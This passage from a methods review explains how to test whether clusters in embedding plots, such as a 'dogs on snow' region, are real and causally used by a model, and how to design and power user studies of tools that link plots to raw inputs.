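People also find patterns in sets of examples chosen at random. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had pairs of annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one did in another 11, so at least one annotator saw a pattern in just over half of the random sets.

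A fair test of "dogs on snow" mixes photographs from inside and outside the region and hides where each one comes from until somebody has scored them all. Photographs from the rest of the dataset make an easy comparison, though, because most of them show neither dogs nor snow. Near misses, which match only part of the description, are more useful. If the photographs have tags for the animal and the background, the user can count them all:

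| Photographs | In the dataset | In the region | Share in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on snow | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| Other animals on snow | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Dogs elsewhere | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Other animals elsewhere | 39,975 | 0 | 0% |

The classifier seems to have grouped these photographs by snow. Dogs on snow make up 97.5% of the region, but other animals on snow are just as likely to fall in it, and dogs on grass or indoors never do. The region is full of dogs only because nearly all the snow scenes in this dataset contain dogs. A sample from inside the region could not have shown this, however large it was.

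Twenty-five photographs is a small sample. If the dataset had contained no other animals on snow, the user would have needed more photographs to choose between "snow" and "dogs on snow".

### Writing down the claim

Users can easily move from one claim to a much stronger one. "This region contains mostly snow scenes" is about the plot, and the sample has already settled it. "The classifier represents snow scenes as similar to one another" is about embedding space, so the user has to calculate distances there to test it. "The classifier uses snow to decide that a dog is a husky" is about behaviour, so the user has to intervene to test it.

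Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, built this distinction into a checklist for forecasting models. They score how well an internal feature tracks something measurable in the signal, such as its slope, separately from how much the forecast changes when they remove the feature. The forecast may hardly depend on a feature that follows the slope closely.

The user should also write down in advance what would refute the claim. For the claim about embedding space, a refuting result could be that a snow scene's nearest neighbours are mostly photographs of the same animal on other backgrounds.

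### Neighbours in embedding space

The most direct check is to find the ten nearest neighbours of each selected photograph in embedding space and calculate what share of them are also in the region. For a random set of 800 photographs out of 50,000, the expected share is 1.6%. If the measured share is 90%, the region is a real neighbourhood and not an artefact of the projection.

Another check compares these neighbours with the ones on the plot. Let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of photograph $i$ in embedding space and $\hat N_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest on the plot. The neighbour overlap for a selection $S$ is

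$$O_k(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap \hat N_k(i)|}{k}$$

De Bodt and colleagues averaged this kind of score over a whole plot. Averaging over only the selected region is a better test of a claim about that region, because a plot that is faithful in most places can still be wrong there.

Overlap treats all errors alike. A dot that should have been the 11th nearest costs as much as one that should have been the 40,000th. Two widely used scores, trustworthiness and continuity, take the size of the error into account:

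$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{j \in \hat N_k(i) \setminus N_k(i)} \big(r(i,j) - k\big)$$

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{j \in N_k(i) \setminus \hat N_k(i)} \big(\hat r(i,j) - k\big)$$

Here $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in embedding space (1 for the nearest), and $\hat r(i,j)$ is its rank on the plot. Trustworthiness adds up the false neighbours, each weighted by how far down the true list it is. Continuity does the same for missing neighbours. The fraction in front scales both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible, as long as $k$ is less than half of $n$.

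For the six photographs in the toy example, with $k = 2$, the plot gets the neighbours of five photographs right. The exception is the brown dog on grass. On the plot, its two nearest neighbours are the black dog and the car, but in embedding space the car comes third, just behind the dog on the sofa. There is one false neighbour and one missing neighbour, each wrong by a single rank, so

$$T(2) = C(2) = 1 - \frac{2}{6 \cdot 2 \cdot 5} \approx 0.97$$

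This is an excellent score, even though the plot puts the car much too close to the black dog. The scores depend only on ranks, and the car is the black dog's second-nearest photograph. High scores therefore don't show that a visible gap is real. To check the gap, the user has to compare actual distances, for example from each snow scene to the rest of the region and to the nearest photographs outside it.

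Both scores also concern single points. False neighbours can make separate clusters overlap, and missing neighbours can split one cluster into several, as Cutura, Sadler and colleagues (2026) explain in *ISilDR*. In *Measuring and Explaining the Inter-Cluster Reliability of Multidimensional Projections*, Jeon, Ko and colleagues propose two measures, Steadiness and Cohesiveness, of how well a projection preserves relations between whole clusters.

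Some tools colour the plot by true distance for a quick check. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) describes a technique by Michaël Aupetit in which the user points at one item and the plot colours every dot by its distance from that item in the original data. A false neighbour appears as a dot close to the cursor with a colour that indicates a large distance.

### Running the projection again

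*Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on why analysts reach unreliable conclusions from projections. The causes include poor settings and unstable methods. The user can test for both by rerunning UMAP, say ten times, with different random seeds and numbers of neighbours, and colouring the 800 saved photographs in each plot. If the photographs scatter in some runs, the visual cluster is doubtful.

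*dtour* (2026) describes a tool that turns such a series of plots into an animation. Its developers tried it on 70,000 small pictures of clothes. They made a sequence of layouts from one network of neighbours, gradually increasing the repulsion between points. In the layout most like UMAP, 96 dots, all short trousers, formed a tight cluster among the shirts, dresses and pullovers, far from the other trousers. The developers went back to a layout with less repulsion, saw that the same dots were spread out, and concluded that the tight cluster was an artefact.

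Every picture in that cluster fits the description "short trousers", so looking at a sample would not have revealed a problem. The evidence against the cluster is not conclusive either, because it comes from another two-dimensional layout, which also has distortions. Counting neighbours among the original pictures would have shown whether the cluster is real.

A cluster that appears in every run may still not be real, because all the runs use the same method and can exaggerate the same weak group. Changing the settings may also fix one error and cause another, as it did in a simulation in *Casting Multiple Shadows* (Lee, Laa and Cook, 2020). The simulation had 3,000 points along a tree with ten branches in 100 dimensions. With default settings, t-SNE broke the main branch into three pieces. Lee, Laa and Cook then raised the perplexity from 30 to 100 and started the layout from the first two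 principal components instead of random positions. The new plot showed the ends of the tree as three groups, but it put the tips of two branches close together when they were really at opposite ends.

### Tours of embedding space

Lee and colleagues noticed the misplaced tips by brushing them in a plot that they had linked to a *tour*, an animated sequence of flat views of the data from different angles. In each frame, the position of a point is

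$$y_i(t) = A_t^\top z_i$$

where the two columns of $A_t$ are directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1. The program picks new directions, often at random, and turns smoothly towards them. In Lee and colleagues' software, called liminal, the t-SNE plot and the tour are side by side, with brushing linked in both directions.

Like a PCA plot, a frame of a tour never stretches distances, so if the snow scenes separate from the other photographs in any frame, the gap also exists in the full embedding space. Overlap in one frame doesn't rule out a gap, because the two groups may still separate in another.

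In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, the data had a cluster made up of smaller ones. The t-SNE plot separated the smaller clusters correctly but placed them too far apart. When the researchers brushed these clusters on the plot, the tour showed that they were much closer together.

Tours become harder to use as the number of dimensions grows, so analysts usually tour only the leading principal components. For a dataset of mouse retina cells, Lee and colleagues toured five components, which accounted for about 20% of the variance. A gap that lay mostly in the other 80% would not have appeared. They also had to cut the data to 4,590 cells, about a tenth of the total, because the interface was slow.

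The newer tool handles much more data and runs smoothly with 5 million points on a laptop. *dtour* checks a UMAP plot of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains against a tour of the data's first eight principal components. One type of cell, from the choroid plexus, formed two distant clusters on the UMAP plot but stayed together throughout the tour. Blood cells formed an isolated island on the UMAP plot, but the tour showed no comparable gap. UMAP probably created both the split and the island. However, the tour went through the components two at a time, so it could have missed a gap that depends on several of them together.

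Both papers contain only demonstrations by the tools' developers. They don't show how often other people would spot the same errors.

### A brush that moves the dots

All these checks come after the selection. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2022), in *Distortion-aware Brushing for Reliable Cluster Analysis in Multidimensional Projections*, correct the plot while the user is selecting:

1. The user moves a round cursor over some dots. The program picks the one in the densest part of embedding space, together with its close neighbours under the cursor, as seeds.
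2. If the user pauses for 0.8 seconds, the program works out how close every other point is to the seeds in embedding space.
3. It moves the closest points in among the seeds and pushes unrelated ones away. It places uncertain cases in a ring around the seeds, further out if they are less close.
4. The user drags the cursor over the ring to add points. The program then updates the closeness of the remaining points and moves them again.

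The closeness of a point $p$ to the brushed set $B$ is

$$\text{closeness}(p, B) = \frac{\sum_{q \in N(p) \cap B} \text{sim}(p, q)}{\sum_{q \in N(p)} \text{sim}(p, q)}$$

where $N(p)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of $p$, and $\text{sim}(p, q)$ is high if $p$ and $q$ have many nearest neighbours in common. If all of a point's neighbours are in the brushed set, its closeness is 1, and if none are, it is 0. A brush that starts on a snow scene would pull in similar snow scenes from elsewhere on the plot and push out false neighbours.

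Jeon and colleagues tested the brush in two studies with 12 people each. Every participant did 36 trials, nine with the new brush and nine with each of three older ones. The older brushes turn the area painted on the plot into a region of the original space. In each trial, participants tried to select all examples of one handwritten digit on a plot that showed thumbnails instead of dots. The researchers scored each selection by F1, which is high only if the selection contains most of the right points and few wrong ones.

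The first study varied the distortion. With little distortion, all four brushes scored above 0.85 on average and did not differ significantly. With many false or missing neighbours, accuracy fell significantly with the older brushes but not with the new one. The second study varied the shape of the clusters, and the new brush was again the most accurate. It was also significantly slower than the others in both studies. Of the 24 participants, 20 felt most confident with it, and 16 said it took practice.

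The studies don't include an ordinary lasso, which most tools offer. They use digits chosen to be well separated in the original data, with at most four clusters of 200 points each, so the results don't show what happens when there is no clear cluster. Participants could also see the digits, so they could correct mistakes by eye.

In real use, if someone corrects a selection by eye and adds only points that look like dogs on snow, a random sample from the selection will fit that description because the points were chosen to match it. The user then needs other data to test the description. Jeon and colleagues warn that moving points in the plot may reinforce confirmation bias, and their tool can return the points to their original positions.

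### Fresh data and the BERT illusion

The sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues showed their annotators came from a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its last layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers, which they call neurons. A common way to find out what a neuron represents is to read the sentences that give it the highest values. They did this for neuron 221 with sentences from several sources:

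| Source | Typical top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | historical events, beginning with a date |
| Novels | characters taking objects out of pockets and bags |

Anyone who had looked at only one dataset would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion. Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the neurons the annotators examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. They found one about as often (82%) in the top sentences for random directions in embedding space, though there is no reason to expect a random direction to have a meaning of its own.

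The explanation also applies to brushed regions. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the direction is meaningful. Each dataset also occupies its own part of embedding space, so the kinds of sentences at the far end differ between datasets. Part of the effect came from the annotators, some of whom found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

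A region of embedding space contains similar inputs for the same reason, so we should expect the photographs in the snow region to have something in common. What they share may depend on which photographs the team happened to collect.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. They checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of the word-neuron pairs they tested showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

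For the snow region, the user could run photographs from wildlife cameras and ski resorts through the same classifier. Before looking at the results, the user should set a rule for which photographs belong to the region. For instance, a new photograph might count as inside if at least six of its ten nearest neighbours among the original photographs are inside. The user should find these neighbours in embedding space, because UMAP can place new points misleadingly. If the photographs inside the region show foxes and skiers on snow, the result is consistent with the claim about snow. If they include white vans and bed linen, the classifier may be grouping photographs by whiteness. Photographs held back from the original collection would be a weaker test, since they would share its peculiarities.

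Simplified copies of a model have a related problem. To study a model, researchers sometimes replace its embeddings with a version that has fewer dimensions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that such a copy can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new kinds of data.

### Changing the embedding and watching the output

A pattern can pass every test so far and still make no difference to what the model does. Suppose the classifier computes its score for "husky" from the embedding as $w^\top z + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fixed numbers it learned in training. Let $s$ be the average embedding of dogs on snow minus the average embedding of dogs on grass. Adding $\lambda s$ to the embedding of a dog on grass changes the husky score by

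$$\lambda\, w^\top s$$

If $s = (4, 0, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1, 2)$, the change is zero for any $\lambda$. Snow would then separate the dots clearly on the plot without affecting the husky score.

Deeper inside a model there is no such simple formula, so researchers change the embedding, run the remaining layers and look at the result. This is called steering. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, steered MOMENT and Chronos, another family of pretrained time-series models. They generated many constant series and sine waves and recorded their embeddings at every layer. At each layer, they subtracted the median embedding of the constant series from that of the sine waves. They then ran the model on a constant series and added this difference, multiplied by $\lambda$, to its embeddings during the run.

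Steering changed the output from a constant line to a periodic one. A vector for rising trends made the output rise, and mixing it with the first vector produced a rising wave. The later layers therefore respond to these differences between embeddings, which no plot could have established. The effect required changing the embeddings at all positions in the series, not just one.

The strength $\lambda$ also matters. Wiliński and colleagues found that values below 0.1 usually had no visible effect and values above 2 could produce meaningless output. On a PCA plot, an embedding pushed too far appeared as a more distant point in the same direction, so a reader could not tell from the plot that the output no longer made sense.

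They also steered 30 recordings of normal heartbeats towards abnormal ones, and a classifier then labelled all 30 as abnormal. This is weaker evidence than the periodic output because the classifier used MOMENT's embeddings, which the steering had moved towards those it had learned to classify as abnormal. Steering with a random vector of the same length would be a useful control for either experiment. If that changes the output in the same way, the original direction has no special meaning.

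### Removing one feature at a time

The difference between two groups can mix several properties. For example, snow scenes may also be brighter and have fewer people. Some researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features out of thousands, hoping that each feature will have a single meaning. *TimeSAE*, a 2026 paper, applies one to the largest MOMENT model and reports that changing single features shifts the forecasts in a predictable, linear way. The rewritten embeddings captured 79% of the variance of the originals, so the features left out some of what the model computes.

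A model does not necessarily rely on the features that people can name. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the largest Chronos model and tried to label each feature by comparing it with synthetic series whose trends, cycles and jumps were known. The last layer of the encoder had the largest share of labelled features, at 60%, compared with 26% in a middle layer. Mishra then removed 64 features from each layer and measured the forecast error, where lower is better. Removing features harmed the forecasts least in the last layer, where the error fell from 3.62 to 2.73. In the middle layer, it rose from 2.61 to 25.32.

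The same paper also shows how an intervention can mislead. Mishra removed 392 features one at a time, found that the error rose every time, and concluded that they all mattered. But in the larger of two tests on the last layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost exactly the same amount, about 2.4, and the error stayed flat as more of them were removed together. Most of the rise probably came from replacing the embedding with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which happened no matter which feature was removed.

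Liu and Xie avoid this by comparing the copy without the feature to the complete copy, so both contain the copying error. They also subtract the feature from the original embedding to check that the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Even so, they call the result a measure of sensitivity rather than a causal effect.

### Can an intervention create its own illusion?

Researchers also test a direction by replacing the part of one input's embedding that lies along it with the corresponding part from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, argues that this swap can change the output even if the model does not normally use the direction.

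For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 0 for grass and 2 for snow, but later layers ignore it. They use the second, which is 0 for every photograph. The model's output therefore never depends on snow. Now take the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes. Replacing a grass scene's component along the diagonal with a snow scene's changes the grass scene's embedding from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value that no photograph produces, so the output changes and the model appears to use snow.

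In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute how much this matters. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. They agree that the examples have helped the field.

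The dispute is mainly about directions that researchers find by searching for an effect on the output. In the small example, the average snow scene minus the average grass scene is (2, 0), and adding that difference to a grass scene would correctly leave the output unchanged. Real embeddings are less tidy, so a useful check is whether a steered embedding is still close to the embeddings of real photographs.

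For the snow region, the user can also edit the photographs, replacing the grass behind a dog with snow and leaving the dog unchanged. This tests the whole classifier and needs no assumption about directions, although a clumsy edit may add other changes, such as a hard edge around the dog. Replacing the grass with sand in the same way would show how much the editing itself affects the score. If snow raises the husky score much more than sand does, the classifier uses snow, or something that comes with it, such as brightness. If neither changes the score, the region may still be a good group of snow scenes, but it doesn't explain how the classifier recognises huskies.

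## How to test whether linking helps

The steps above can show whether the classifier uses snow to recognise huskies, but not whether the link between plot and photographs made this easier to discover. Testing that requires an experiment in which some participants have the link, others don't, and the researchers already know the right answers.

### What to compare

Suppose researchers want to know whether linking helps people understand the animal classifier. They assign each participant at random to one of three tools:

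| Tool | Plot | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Linked plot | yes | appear when the user selects dots |
| Plot alone | yes | none |
| Grid alone | no | the same collection, in random order |

All three tools use the same classifier and data, both plots use the same projection, and all participants get the same labels, instructions and time. If the linked version also had a better projection, nobody could tell whether the linking or the projection had helped.

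Comparing the linked plot with the plot alone measures the effect of access to the photographs. This test is easy to pass, since people can hardly guess that snow matters without seeing the photographs, and almost any way of showing them some would help. Comparing the linked plot with the grid is a harder test. If people do just as well with the grid, they benefited from looking at examples and didn't need the plot to find them.

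Researchers can let grid users scroll through the whole collection, which tests whether the plot helps people choose what to look at. Or they can show each grid user the same photographs that one user of the linked plot opened, in the same order. Any remaining difference between the groups then comes from seeing where the photographs lie on the plot. A stricter control shows the plot and the grid side by side without connecting them, so that only the link is missing.

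*ExCritique* (2026) comes close to the grid comparison. It describes a tool for checking the explanations an AI model gives for its answers about images. Sixteen people used both the tool, which links a UMAP plot to the examples, and a spreadsheet with the same information. They reported more problems when using the tool, but it also let them filter examples by score, which the spreadsheet did not. Several participants singled out the filters as useful, so the plot may have contributed little. The plot also used embeddings from a separate text encoder rather than from the model that wrote the explanations.

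Participants' background knowledge can distort any of these comparisons. *Model Literacy* (2026) points out that people may be able to read a scatter plot but not reason from it if they don't know the embedding behind it. Researchers may then blame the interface for mistakes that a short lesson would have prevented. They can reduce this problem by teaching all participants what distances on the plot do and don't mean, and testing them on it before the main task.

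### Outcomes with a right answer

One way to measure understanding is to ask participants to predict the model's output on new inputs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 200 people and a simulated time-series classifier. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the last 20 counted. The series were artificial, so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

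This is harder with photographs, because if the animal classifier is right 90% of the time, anyone who recognises the animals can predict about 90% of its outputs without understanding it. The test should focus on images where the suspected rule and common sense give different answers, such as huskies on grass and other dogs on snow. Participants should also describe the rule, because Baer and colleagues found that some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern.

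The researchers could also plant a flaw in the classifier. They could train it on photographs in which every husky stands on snow, confirm by editing backgrounds that it relies on snow, and ask participants what is wrong with it. Some participants should get a classifier without the flaw, because otherwise a person who blames the background every time would get a perfect score. A fair study includes both flaws that produce a neat visual cluster, which favour the linked plot, and flaws that affect inputs scattered across the plot, which favour the grid.

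Participants can also explore freely and report whatever they find, which is closer to real use. The researchers then calculate what share of the reported findings is false. *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) did this using synthetic datasets with known patterns, and over 60% of the findings were false. With embeddings, scorers could check a claim about a group against distances in embedding space, and a claim about the model's behaviour by intervening on the model. Scorers shouldn't know which tool each finding came from. They also need to count the true findings, since a participant who reports nothing makes no false claims.

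The share of false findings depends on what participants think they should do. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, argue that it is hard to call a 60% rate bad if participants may have believed that true findings were worth a lot and false ones cost nothing. They therefore paid people according to the quality of their decisions. For example, suppose a true finding earns 10 points and a false one loses 30. Reporting a finding that is true with probability $p$ pays off on average only if

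$$10p > 30(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.75$$

Without a penalty, the best strategy is to report everything.

Finally, participants can state how confident they are in each finding, which can reveal over-trust that a study measuring only accuracy would miss. Suppose people with the plot alone are right 60% of the time and 65% confident on average, while those with the linked plot are right 70% of the time and 90% confident. The link has improved accuracy but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 5 to 20 percentage points.

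A small gap isn't enough, though. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always answers "60% sure" has no gap, but this confidence doesn't help anyone tell the true findings from the false ones. The Brier score takes both problems into account:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the person's stated confidence that finding $i$ is true, and $o_i$ is 1 if the finding is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If six of ten findings are true, a person who is 60% sure of each scores 0.24, and one who is 90% sure of each scores 0.33. A person who is 90% sure of the six true findings and 20% sure of the four false ones scores 0.02.

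### Ratings, task times and case studies

Most studies use measures that are easier to collect. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, lists rating scales and NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, among the common measures. Ratings can show whether people like a tool and would use it again, and often which parts confuse them, but they are a poor substitute for a test of understanding. In an exploratory analysis, Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were completely correct. If the same is true of embedding plots, ratings are least informative when the plot is distorted.

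Task time is meaningful only alongside accuracy. People may work faster with a linked plot because it leads them straight to the relevant photographs, or because it suggests a plausible explanation and they stop checking. The distortion-aware brush described earlier was more accurate than the alternatives but slower, so it would have ranked last on time alone.

In a case study, an expert uses the tool on a real problem and the researchers describe what happened. This can show that a discovery is possible with the tool, and it can reveal uses and problems that nobody thought to test. *Complex Cognition* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a case study cannot establish that the tool caused the result. The expert might have made the same discovery with a folder of images. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) adds that a single success is very different from showing that experts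 do better on average with the tool than without it. Papers typically present one to three successes and rarely say how long the researchers searched for them.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose each participant gives one answer, such as naming the planted flaw, and the researchers expect 60% to get it right with one tool and 75% with another. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (the significance level). The number of people needed in each group is approximately

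$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.60$, $p_2 = 0.75$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.675. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The numerator is about 3.42 and the denominator is 0.0225, so each group needs about 152 people, or 456 for all three tools.

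Smaller differences take far more people to detect. If the grid already brings people to 70%, detecting a further rise to 75% takes about 1,250 people per group. A study large enough to show that the linked plot beats the plot alone may therefore be much too small to compare the linked plot with the grid.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of participants. With $m$ answers per person, it becomes roughly

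$$n_m = 152 \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If $\rho$ is 0, a correct answer tells us nothing about whether that person will get the next question right. If it is 1, each person gets everything right or everything wrong, and extra questions add nothing.

| Answers per person | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
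| 1 | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| 10 | 16 | 29 | 57 |
| 20 | 8 | 23 | 51 |

With $\rho = 0.3$, each group needs at least 46 people, however many questions each person answers. Baer and colleagues had about 50 people per group and scored 20 answers from each. By this formula, that would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 75% if $\rho$ was no higher than about 0.3. But $\rho$ may well have been higher. In their study, less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well instead of lowering everyone's accuracy a little, which suggests that people tended either to grasp the rule or to miss it.

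The formula assumes that all pairs of answers from one person are equally correlated and that people neither learn nor tire during the test. Planted flaws can easily violate these assumptions, because a participant who has found one background flaw will look for another. Ten classifiers with similar flaws therefore provide much less information than ten independent questions. Twenty questions about a single classifier also provide little evidence about whether linking helps with other models, even if many people answer them.

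Each participant can also use two tools in turn, as in the study of *ExCritique*. This keeps stable differences between people, such as experience with machine learning, from affecting the comparison. Each tool needs a different dataset, and the order of the tools must be balanced across participants. The design doesn't work if the first tool teaches people what to look for with the second.

### How researchers usually evaluate these tools

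Few published evaluations resemble this design. Huang and colleagues surveyed 122 embedding approaches, of which 84 came with some evaluation of their visual or interactive parts. Authors most often emphasised usefulness, in 35 cases. Accuracy came up in 22, though this may mean the algorithm's accuracy rather than the users'.

Subramonyam and Hullman examined 52 papers on visualization for machine learning. All used case studies, 65% collected users' opinions, and only eight (15%) measured how well users performed. These figures probably overstate how common evaluation is in the field, because the sample excluded papers without any evaluation.

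Zhang found a similar pattern in 230 papers on visual analytics systems from three major conferences between 2007 and 2021. About 48% used case studies and 32% interviews, while fewer than 7% ran experiments. Zhang attributes the small number of experiments to the difficulty of controlling complex tasks with vague goals, which people may approach in very different ways. Zhang suggests testing a system's core components instead of the whole system. The difficulty matters less when testing linking, because it is a single component that researchers can switch off.

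Evaluation has become more common, but comparisons have not. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 200 visualization papers, and *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) gives the figures for a later review of 542.

| Evaluation | Earlier review | Later review |
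|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 36% |
| Standard user study | 19% | 24% |
| Comparison with another tool | 6% | 5% |

Most papers on explainable AI also don't test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) that did. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on words in titles and abstracts. An earlier review of 300 papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five did. Many of the 128 only asked people whether they found the output explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

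Studies that do involve people are usually small. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) reports a median of 12 participants, compared with 9 in a 2013 survey of visualization research. If 12 people are split into two groups of six and each answers one yes-or-no question, a standard exact test finds a significant difference only if one group has at least five more correct answers than the other. A study of this size would almost certainly miss a rise in correct answers from 60% to 75%.

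## What user studies have found

No published study seems to compare the same embedding plot with and without access to the raw inputs. De Bodt and colleagues note in their review of projection methods that user studies of any kind are relatively rare in this field, and the few they cite mostly concern the plots themselves. According to those studies, the most effective projection method depends on the task, and people tend to use the methods without considering what each one is designed to preserve. De Bodt and colleagues call for larger studies that give participants specific goals.

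Existing studies of linked plots either compare two complete tools, which differ in many ways at once, or try out one tool by itself, so they can't settle whether linking helps. Some tested related questions, such as how best to arrange the inputs on the screen, and several recorded which features people relied on.

### Ten dog breeds in two tools

In *Parallel Embeddings* (2020), Arendt, Nur and colleagues tested their tool of the same name against Google's Embedding Projector. Parallel Embeddings lets users compare two models, two layers or two stages of training. It projects each set of embeddings with UMAP, groups the dots into clusters and draws the two sets of clusters side by side. Lines join clusters that contain the same inputs, so a user can see, for example, one cluster on the left split into three on the right. Selecting a cluster shows its photographs in a grid, along with bar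 charts of labels such as the true breed and the model's prediction.

The participants were 24 master's and doctoral students in computer science and data science. The researchers had screened 33 volunteers with questions about deep learning, and six failed. Half of the participants described themselves as experts who build and extend models, and half as practitioners who apply them.

The model was an image classifier trained on photographs of ten dog breeds. Some participants compared the classifier after two passes through the training data (76.9% accurate) with the same classifier after 20 passes (80.3% accurate). The others compared two layers of the fully trained classifier. The researchers balanced the groups, with about 12 people making each comparison. Everyone used both tools, and half started with each. Because the Embedding Projector shows only one set of embeddings at a time,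 participants had it open in two windows on two monitors.

Participants had to name the breeds the classifier most often got wrong, the breeds it confused them with, and the breeds it most often got right. They also had to say which breeds the second version of the classifier handled better or worse than the first. Arendt and colleagues worked out the correct answers from 1,000 test photographs. They scored each person's precision (the share of the named breeds that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct breeds the person named).

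Average scores were higher with Parallel Embeddings, but the difference was significant only for recall on the question about which breeds had changed. Participants also answered that question significantly faster. Across all the questions, they were significantly faster when comparing stages of training, but not when comparing layers.

Both tools showed the photographs, although Arendt and colleagues suspect that those in the Embedding Projector were too small to be usable. If they were, the study came closer to comparing people with and without raw inputs than its design suggests. But none of the scored questions required looking at the photographs. They were all about true and predicted breeds, and participants could have answered them from a table counting how often the classifier mistook each breed for each of the others. Some participants liked the photographs because they didn't know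 all the breeds by sight. Others found them less helpful and wanted the breed names attached.

The experiment tests a link between two plots. Parallel Embeddings showed people where a group of photographs went from one plot to the other, while Embedding Projector users had to look up each photograph again in a second window. The better recall with Parallel Embeddings is some evidence that linking two views of the same items helps people compare them, but other differences between the tools could also have affected recall. Parallel Embeddings showed clusters, while the Embedding Projector showed single dots in a three-dimensional UMAP plot and had many features that nobody needed for these questions.

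Participants used both tools on the same photographs, so working with the first also affected how they used the second. They took an average of about 28 minutes with their first tool and 19 with their second. Those who began with Parallel Embeddings tended to survey all the clusters before examining any, while those who began with the Embedding Projector worked through one cluster at a time. Both groups mostly kept their approach when they switched tools. Balancing the order keeps these effects from favouring either tool on average. Arendt and colleagues also compared times for the first tool alone and found a similar advantage for their own tool.

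### Nested boxes or a t-SNE grid

In *DendroMap* (IEEE VIS 2022), Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues compared two ways of arranging image thumbnails. Their tool, also called DendroMap, repeatedly merges the most similar images and groups in embedding space until they form a tree. It draws the groups as nested boxes filled with thumbnails, and clicking a box opens the smaller groups inside it. The other arrangement was a t-SNE plot converted into a grid of evenly spaced slots, each filled with a nearby image so that no thumbnails overlap. Clicking on the grid zooms in once, to the images closest to the click.

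Twenty students, who had each taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, used both tools. To limit carry-over, each student saw different images in each tool, such as animals and plants in one and man-made objects in the other. Both tools used the same embeddings from an image classifier. Bertucci and colleagues also removed the list of similar images from both tools so that students wouldn't rely on it instead of the main view.

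| Task | Measure | t-SNE grid | DendroMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 40 classes of image into four groups | share of classes covered | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Same task | overlap between groups (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Sort the images of one class into groups | share of images covered | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Find two large groups that the classifier gets right | classifier's accuracy on them | 92.2% | 93.2% |
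| Estimate proportions, such as the share of red cars | median error (0 is perfect) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Find a particular image (two tasks) | people who succeeded | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Find an image with a wrong label | answers judged reasonable | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

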